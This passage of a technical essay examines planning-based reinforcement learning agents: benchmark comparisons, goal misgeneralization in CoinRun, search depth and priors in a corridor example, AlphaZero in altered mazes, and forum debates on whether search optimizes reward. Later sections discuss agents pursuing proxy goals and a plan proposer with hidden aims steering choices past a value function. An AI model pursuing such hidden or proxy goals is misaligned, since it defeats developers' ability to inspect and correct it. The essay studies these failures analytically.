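| MR.Q with planner | None | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
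| TD-MPC2 | None | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | Constrains the policy | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | Imitates the planner | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Lowest of ten values | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q did best in three of the four groups, but planning brought a clear gain over MR.Q only on the humanoid tasks. The difference on Gym is within the margin of error, and MR.Q, which does not plan, scored slightly higher on DeepMind Control. Using the lowest of ten value estimates in TD-MPC2 raised its scores by only 0.02 to 0.11, so much of MRS.Q's lead comes from MR.Q, the agent it builds on.

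Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation works less well because the planner's choices, which the policy network learns to copy, change quickly during training. The table provides some support for this, but BMPC's first place on DeepMind Control shows that imitation can work well.

Other methods subtract a penalty when several value functions disagree. Spieler and Behnke do this at every step of a plan. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) penalise only the value at the end of the plan. They also make two other changes to TD-M(PC)²: the value target includes up to three real rewards before it uses an estimate, and the policy network gives more weight to actions from successful episodes.

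The combination, PL-MPC, scored higher than TD-M(PC)² on eight of thirteen humanoid tasks and lower on five. On the hardest balancing task, the average score rose from 98 to 387, but with a standard deviation of 255 between training runs. The effect of each part also varied between tasks. Removing the longer value target halved the score on the balancing task but raised it from 466 to 530 on a hurdles task. When a real robot arm had to fit a wrench over a nut, PL-MPC succeeded in 74% of 31 attempts and TD-M(PC)² in 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

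### Removing the separate planner

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, derive a limit on the damage that the mismatch can do in a single update. If π is the planner's policy and β is the policy behind the value estimates, the two policies' value targets differ by at most

γ · max|Q| · √(2 KL(π, β))

where KL is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.02, the targets can differ by up to 20% of the largest value. At a divergence of 0.5 the limit is 99%, so it offers almost no protection. Repeated updates can then add to the error.

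Their method, MBDPO, keeps this divergence small by merging the planner with the policy. It starts from a random action sequence and repeatedly refines it by trying variations in the learned model and moving towards those with higher predicted returns, with a penalty for departing from the behaviour in its stored data. Its actions stayed much closer to the policy network's than TD-MPC2's did. Across 121 tasks in four benchmarks, MBDPO matched or beat the methods compared. When trained on fixed datasets, it kept improving as the network grew from 1.7 million to 340 million parameters.

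## Does planning leave less room for value-goal divergence?

Robotics researchers bring the planner and its value estimates closer together because doing so improves performance. A safety argument for agents that plan with their value estimates is that this leaves less room for a gap between what the value head rates highly and what the agent pursues.

After training, an actor-critic agent's actions don't depend on its critic, so the critic's ratings of new situations may be unrelated to what the actor does in them, and nobody will notice. By contrast, if a planner's value head rates an outcome highly and the search finds a way to reach it, the agent tends to go there. Examining a planner's value head should therefore reveal more about the agent's future behaviour than examining an unused critic.

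This is plausible, but it requires the value head to substantially influence the search. It also concerns only whether values match behaviour, and both can favour the wrong outcome even when they match.

### An actor and a critic with different goals

The actor-critic half of the argument has good experimental support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test, they put it in random places.

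The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than its training goal.

The researchers then examined the critic separately, comparing its ratings of 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The ratings were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also traced which parts of the image raised the ratings, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

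The actor and critic might still have learned the same substitute goal. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's rating peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or turned back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. In this case of value-goal divergence, the critic had learned to rate the wall highly, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned the intended goal.

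One weakness is that the area beyond the wall looked unlike anything in training, so the critic's low ratings there may be little more than errors. But the area was equally unfamiliar to the actor, which still behaved consistently, so the two did generalize differently.

PPO could not prevent this. In the training levels, moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all led to the same reward, so its updates could not distinguish between them.

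Misgeneralization fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level.

None of Langosco's agents planned. If the agent had used the same critic to choose each step by looking one move ahead, it would probably have stayed at the permeable wall. Its behaviour would then have matched the critic's value estimates, but it would still have ignored the coin.

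### A coin on the left and a wall on the right

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a coin 3 steps to its left and a wall 10 steps to its right. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. In training, the coin was always at the wall, but now reaching the wall gives no reward. Whether a deeper search would lead the agent to the coin depends on where the search gets its rewards.

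The discount factor is 0.9. The value head returns 0.9ᵈ when the agent is d steps from the wall, which was correct in training. The example discounts rewards for every step, including the first, so its numbers are 0.9 times those from the earlier backup formula. This does not affect the comparisons.

A search that looks 2 steps ahead does not reach the coin. If the agent moves 2 steps right, it will be 8 steps from the wall, so that path is worth 0.9² × 0.9⁸ = 0.35. If it moves 2 steps left, it will be 12 steps from the wall, and that path is worth only 0.9² × 0.9¹² = 0.23, so the agent goes right.

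A search that looks 3 steps ahead reaches the coin and gets the true reward, worth 0.9³ = 0.73. The path to the right is still worth 0.35, so the agent goes left.

The value head still rates the wall highest. If the agent kept collecting coins this way from many starting points, it would show value-goal divergence, and the divergence would be an improvement. Deeper search makes the agent's choices depend more on real rewards and less on the value head, so it can widen the gap between values and behaviour when the values are wrong.

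If the coin is further away than the wall, the agent has to search deeper to choose it. Suppose the coin lay 12 steps to the left, so that reaching it would be worth 0.28. An agent that walked right would reach the wall after 10 steps and could then only wait there, while the estimated value of that path shrank by 10% per step. The two paths are tied at 12 steps, so the search has to look 13 steps ahead to rank the coin higher.

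MuZero would use its reward head instead of true rewards. That head learned from the same levels, so it may predict a reward of 1 at the wall and 0 for a coin elsewhere. The search would then find no reward three steps to the left, only a position 13 steps from the wall, worth 0.9³ × 0.9¹³ = 0.19. If the search reached the wall, the reward head would predict a reward there, repeating the value head's mistake.

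| Search | Straight right | Straight left | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, true rewards | 0.35 | 0.23 | Right |
| 3 steps, true rewards | 0.35 | 0.73 | Left |
| 3 steps, reward head that learned "wall" | 0.35 | 0.19 | Right |
| 10 steps, reward head that learned "wall" | 0.35 | 0.04 | Right |

With this reward head, the agent goes right at any depth. Its values and behaviour agree perfectly, but it never gets the coin.

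### Adding a prior

The searches in the table examine every path, whereas AlphaZero's search uses its priors to help choose which paths to examine. A policy head trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end might give each left step a prior of 0.01 and each right step 0.99. Suppose the search uses the true rewards and looks at most three steps ahead, with c = 1.5 and untried moves starting at a value of 0, as in the earlier two-move example.

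The first 725 simulations all go right. After 800, only three have gone left, and none of them has reached the coin, because the prior favours turning back at the next position. The agent therefore goes right, even though the coin is within the search's range.

The low prior delays the search again at the second and third steps. By the same calculation, the search first takes two left steps in a row after about 7.7 million simulations and reaches the coin after roughly 400 trillion. Without the three-step limit, the search would try the left side sooner, because the estimates at the wall lose value with every extra step.

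The prior keeps the search away from a real reward in this corridor, but it can also keep the search away from an outcome that the value head rates highly, as it did with move B in the two-move example. If the budget runs out before the search tries such a move, the agent behaves like an actor without a critic, and its values can differ from its behaviour as they did in CoinRun. The forgotten puzzles that Leela still misses after a short search are a milder case.

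The safety argument therefore applies best when the search runs enough simulations for the value estimates to outweigh the prior, but too few for real results to outweigh those estimates.

### AlphaZero in a changed maze

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested a planning agent whose value head had become outdated. They trained AlphaZero to cross an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two horizontal walls blocked the way, one open on the left and the other on the right. After training, the researchers moved the openings.

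The search's simulator used the new maze layout, but the network's only input was the agent's coordinates, so its priors and values still reflected the old layout.

When the researchers swapped the two openings, standard AlphaZero performed badly even with relatively large budgets. A version whose selection rule ignored the prior did better in some of the mazes where both openings were on the same side, but it was still far from solving them reliably because outdated values were enough to mislead the search.

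The search gets stuck at a closed opening because the value head still assigns a high value to the square in front of it. Moving into the wall leaves the agent where it was and carries no penalty, so only the discount factor, 0.95 in these mazes, lowers the estimate. After ten simulated moves into the wall, the estimate is still about 60% of its original value.

The paper's own method, Extra-Deep Planning, makes three changes to the search. It removes the exploration bonus, so the search always follows the highest value. It reuses part of the tree from the previous move. It also blocks any path that returns to a state it has already visited. With all three changes, the agent solved every maze almost perfectly, even with a small budget.

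Preventing loops mattered most. When loops were allowed, the score on the swapped mazes fell to nearly zero at every budget. In one test with a tree of 512 positions, the search stayed near the blocked corner and never got past the obstacle.

The goal stayed in the same place, so this experiment tests whether an agent can find a new route, not whether it has learned the right goal. The networks were also tiny and had no information about the walls. Still, the agent's behaviour fitted its value head well, since it went to where the opening used to be. The agent might therefore have passed a check for value-goal divergence even though it could not reach its goal.

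Extra-Deep Planning gives the value head more influence, because the prior no longer affects which actions the search selects. It succeeds because it blocks loops, so the search has to explore new parts of the maze, where it finds the real reward.

### Following the wrong values

An agent that follows its value head pursues the intended goal only if the value head has learned that goal. KataGo's play against the ring attack, for example, was consistent with a value head that was badly wrong.

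Planning can also make value errors more harmful, as Chang and colleagues found when they added a planner to MR.Q. A planner may choose actions that lead to a state the critic overrates, even if the actor would never visit that state on its own. Without the planner, the error would have no effect after training.

A theorem about goal misgeneralization also applies to planners. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training mazes but to different behaviour in some new ones.

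Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of the training mazes separate the two goals, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can meet this threshold. With ε = 0.02, up to 2% of the training mazes could have the cheese elsewhere.

The theorem also gives a minimum for the lost score. If a share β of the new mazes separate the goals, and pursuing the proxy can lower the score by more than C in each of them, such a policy can fall short of the best possible score by more than βC. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall can exceed 0.45.

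The theorem is about policies, regardless of how the agent computes them, so it also covers agents that search. It shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find one. Langosco's agents improved greatly when only 2% of coins were placed randomly, so training can do better than the theorem's worst case.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the agent's training levels. The adversary picks levels with the highest *regret*, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score in that level. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels.

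In the experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than training on random levels, although some agents still learned the proxy goal. The approach requires that developers can train agents on the levels that reveal the proxy goal and give correct rewards there. It does not depend on planning, so it could improve both actor-critic agents and planners.

### Values as forecasts

Even an accurate value head is not a direct list of what an agent prefers. Leaving discounting aside, a state's value is

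V(s) = Σ_o Pr(o | s, the agent's own play) · R(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, and R(o) is the reward for each. A low value can mean that the outcomes carry little reward, or that the agent is unlikely to achieve the good ones.

Suppose a coin worth 1 lies beyond a pit that the agent falls into 80% of the time. The correct value estimate is 0.2, the same as for an easily reached coin worth 0.2. Someone inspecting the value head could distinguish the two cases by removing the pit, because only the first estimate would then rise to 1.

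An agent's value estimates can also change because it plays better, even if the reward stays the same. If the agent learns to jump over the pit every time, the first estimate should rise to 1, though the reward for the coin hasn't changed. A change in the value head during training is therefore weak evidence that the agent's goals have changed.

High values are just as ambiguous, because they may belong to something that is only a means to reward. In another of Langosco's experiments, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an accurate value head would have assigned a high value to picking up a key. In the test levels, keys outnumbered chests two to one, so half of the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The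 experiment measured only behaviour, but a value head could make the same mistake if it assigned a high value to keys wherever they appeared.

A search tree makes some of these differences visible. In MuZero, an inspector could check whether a path scores well because of predicted rewards or because of the value estimate at its end. Kahng and Fern's *Beyond Value* proposes testing planning agents by examining the inferences they make during tree search, instead of relying only on average scores. In the corridor example, this inspection could find the false reward at the wall before the agent went there. An actor that doesn't search provides no comparable record of the outcomes behind its choice.

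### Does AlphaZero optimize reward?

A dispute on the forum LessWrong also centres on how real rewards influence a search. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward for its own sake. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes his alternative view that reward "has the mechanistic effect of chiseling cognition into the agent's network".

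Turner's post analysed agents that do not plan. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that this leaves out the most important cases, including AlphaZero. Turner replied that AlphaZero is not an exception because, although its value head learns from rewards, the whole system may still pursue something that merely correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. He agreed that a system would optimize reward if most of its planning power came from searching over actual rewards.

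Gwern answered that tree search does this in the limit, where real results outweigh any errors in the value head. He regards the network as a cache that stores approximate search results to save time.

The disagreement is partly about how much search to assume. For a single move, the search value is

Q = (1 − f) · v + f · r

where f is the share of the move's evaluations that come from finished games, v is the average of the value head's estimates, and r is the average of the real results. If the value head puts a move at +0.8 but every finished line is a loss, f has to reach 44% before the search value falls to zero. Early in a chess game, f is close to zero with any realistic budget. Near the end of a game, it can be large.

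Gwern also pointed out that Go and chess programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. This is good evidence that the programs pursue wins rather than large margins. But a value head trained only on wins and losses would produce the same behaviour, so the example does not show whether real results or learned estimates determine their moves.

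Changing the reward after training would be a better test. Suppose someone edited AlphaZero's Connect Four simulator so that completing four in a row lost the game, but left the network unchanged. Early in the game, the agent should still play towards four in a row, as Turner's view implies. Near the end, its search would reach the losses under the new rule, so the agent should avoid completing the row, as Gwern's view implies.

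In one example from these discussions, an agent could get a reward by eating a blueberry but might avoid it because it predicts that the reward would change its network. Jacob Cannell, another participant, replied that EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from less data, would eat the blueberry. If its model predicts a large update from the reward, it has already predicted a high value, and the planner picks the plan with the highest value. He accepted that a value function can diverge from the true reward, but noted that this possibility doesn't show how often it happens.

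| Claim | Conditions it needs | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Turner: AlphaZero need not optimize reward | The value head supplies most evaluations, and its errors are systematic | Endgames and small games, where the search reaches real results |
| Gwern: the search converges on reward | True rewards, an exact simulator, a positive prior for every move and a very large budget | Ordinary budgets, or a learned reward head that is wrong |
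| Cannell: EfficientZero takes the blueberry | The model predicts the blueberry's reward, and the search tries that plan | Rewards unlike any in training, or a very low prior |

These conditions are largely compatible. The corridor agent behaves as Turner expects with a two-step search and as Gwern expects with a three-step search. If its reward head had learned to associate reward with the wall, the agent would miss the coin for the same reason EfficientZero would miss a blueberry whose reward it could not predict.

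### Plan proposers with aims of their own

All three positions assume that the search considers the relevant plans. Another worry is that whatever proposes the plans may have aims that the value estimate cannot detect.

The worry came up in a reply to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*. Byrnes uses *inner alignment* there to mean that a value function's estimate of a plan agrees with the plan's eventual reward. He separates the part of an agent that generates plans and predicts their results from the part that judges whether the results are desirable. For example, if the plan is to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the candy inside, the plan generator predicts whether the lock will open, and the value function rates the prospect of eating candy.

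A LessWrong commenter objected that an accurate value function might not be enough, because the plan generator performs much of the difficult reasoning and could contain an optimizer with its own goals. If that optimizer were more capable than the value function, it could propose plans that the value function rates highly but that serve the optimizer's goals instead.

The proposer could steer the agent toward another aim without much error in the value function's estimates. Suppose 1,000 plans have estimated values within 0.01 of the best, and ten of them also serve that aim. If the proposer offers only those ten, the agent will pick a plan that is still nearly optimal by those estimates, at most 0.01 below the best.

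Byrnes thinks this scenario is unlikely. Developers would design the plan generator's world model to search for accurate descriptions of the world, and he sees little reason for such a search to produce a complete planner with its own goals. He worries more that the planner and value function will work together as designed and carry out a harmful plan.

In a later exchange, he added that the value function never stops learning. If it predicts a reward that does not arrive, training corrects the prediction. This helps only while the agent is still learning, so a chess network released after training keeps its errors even if its plans repeatedly fail.

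*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* gives some evidence that a trained network can contain a planner. It identifies plans, a model of how actions change the state, and something like a value function inside a network trained by reinforcement learning. It describes the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that runs its own optimization process. That makes the commenter's scenario more plausible, but an internal planner may well pursue the same goal as the agent around it. Leela's policy head also appears to look ahead, and it shows no sign of a separate aim.

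A simpler version of the worry does not assume a hidden planner. It appeared in a comment on Byrnes's critique of an AI design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. (*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* answers the same critique by suggesting changes to the design.) The commenter noted that training defines the actor and critic partly in terms of each other. The critic may fail to learn accurate values, and the actor may learn to pursue something other than maximising the critic's output. The CoinRun agents that walked through the wall showed this second failure.

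How much a move proposer can affect an agent's choices depends on the agent's design. AlphaZero's policy head can only delay the search's exploration of a legal move, but if it consistently gave very low priors to one kind of move, it would still influence play at any practical search budget.

In MuZero, a fault in the dynamics function can distort both the choice of plan and the plan's apparent result. In language-model agents whose critic scores only a few sampled steps, the language model has even more control.

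Developers can weaken the policy prior's control over which candidates the search considers by adding candidates from another source, as TD-MPC2 does with random action sequences. However, value estimates are less reliable for these unfamiliar candidates.
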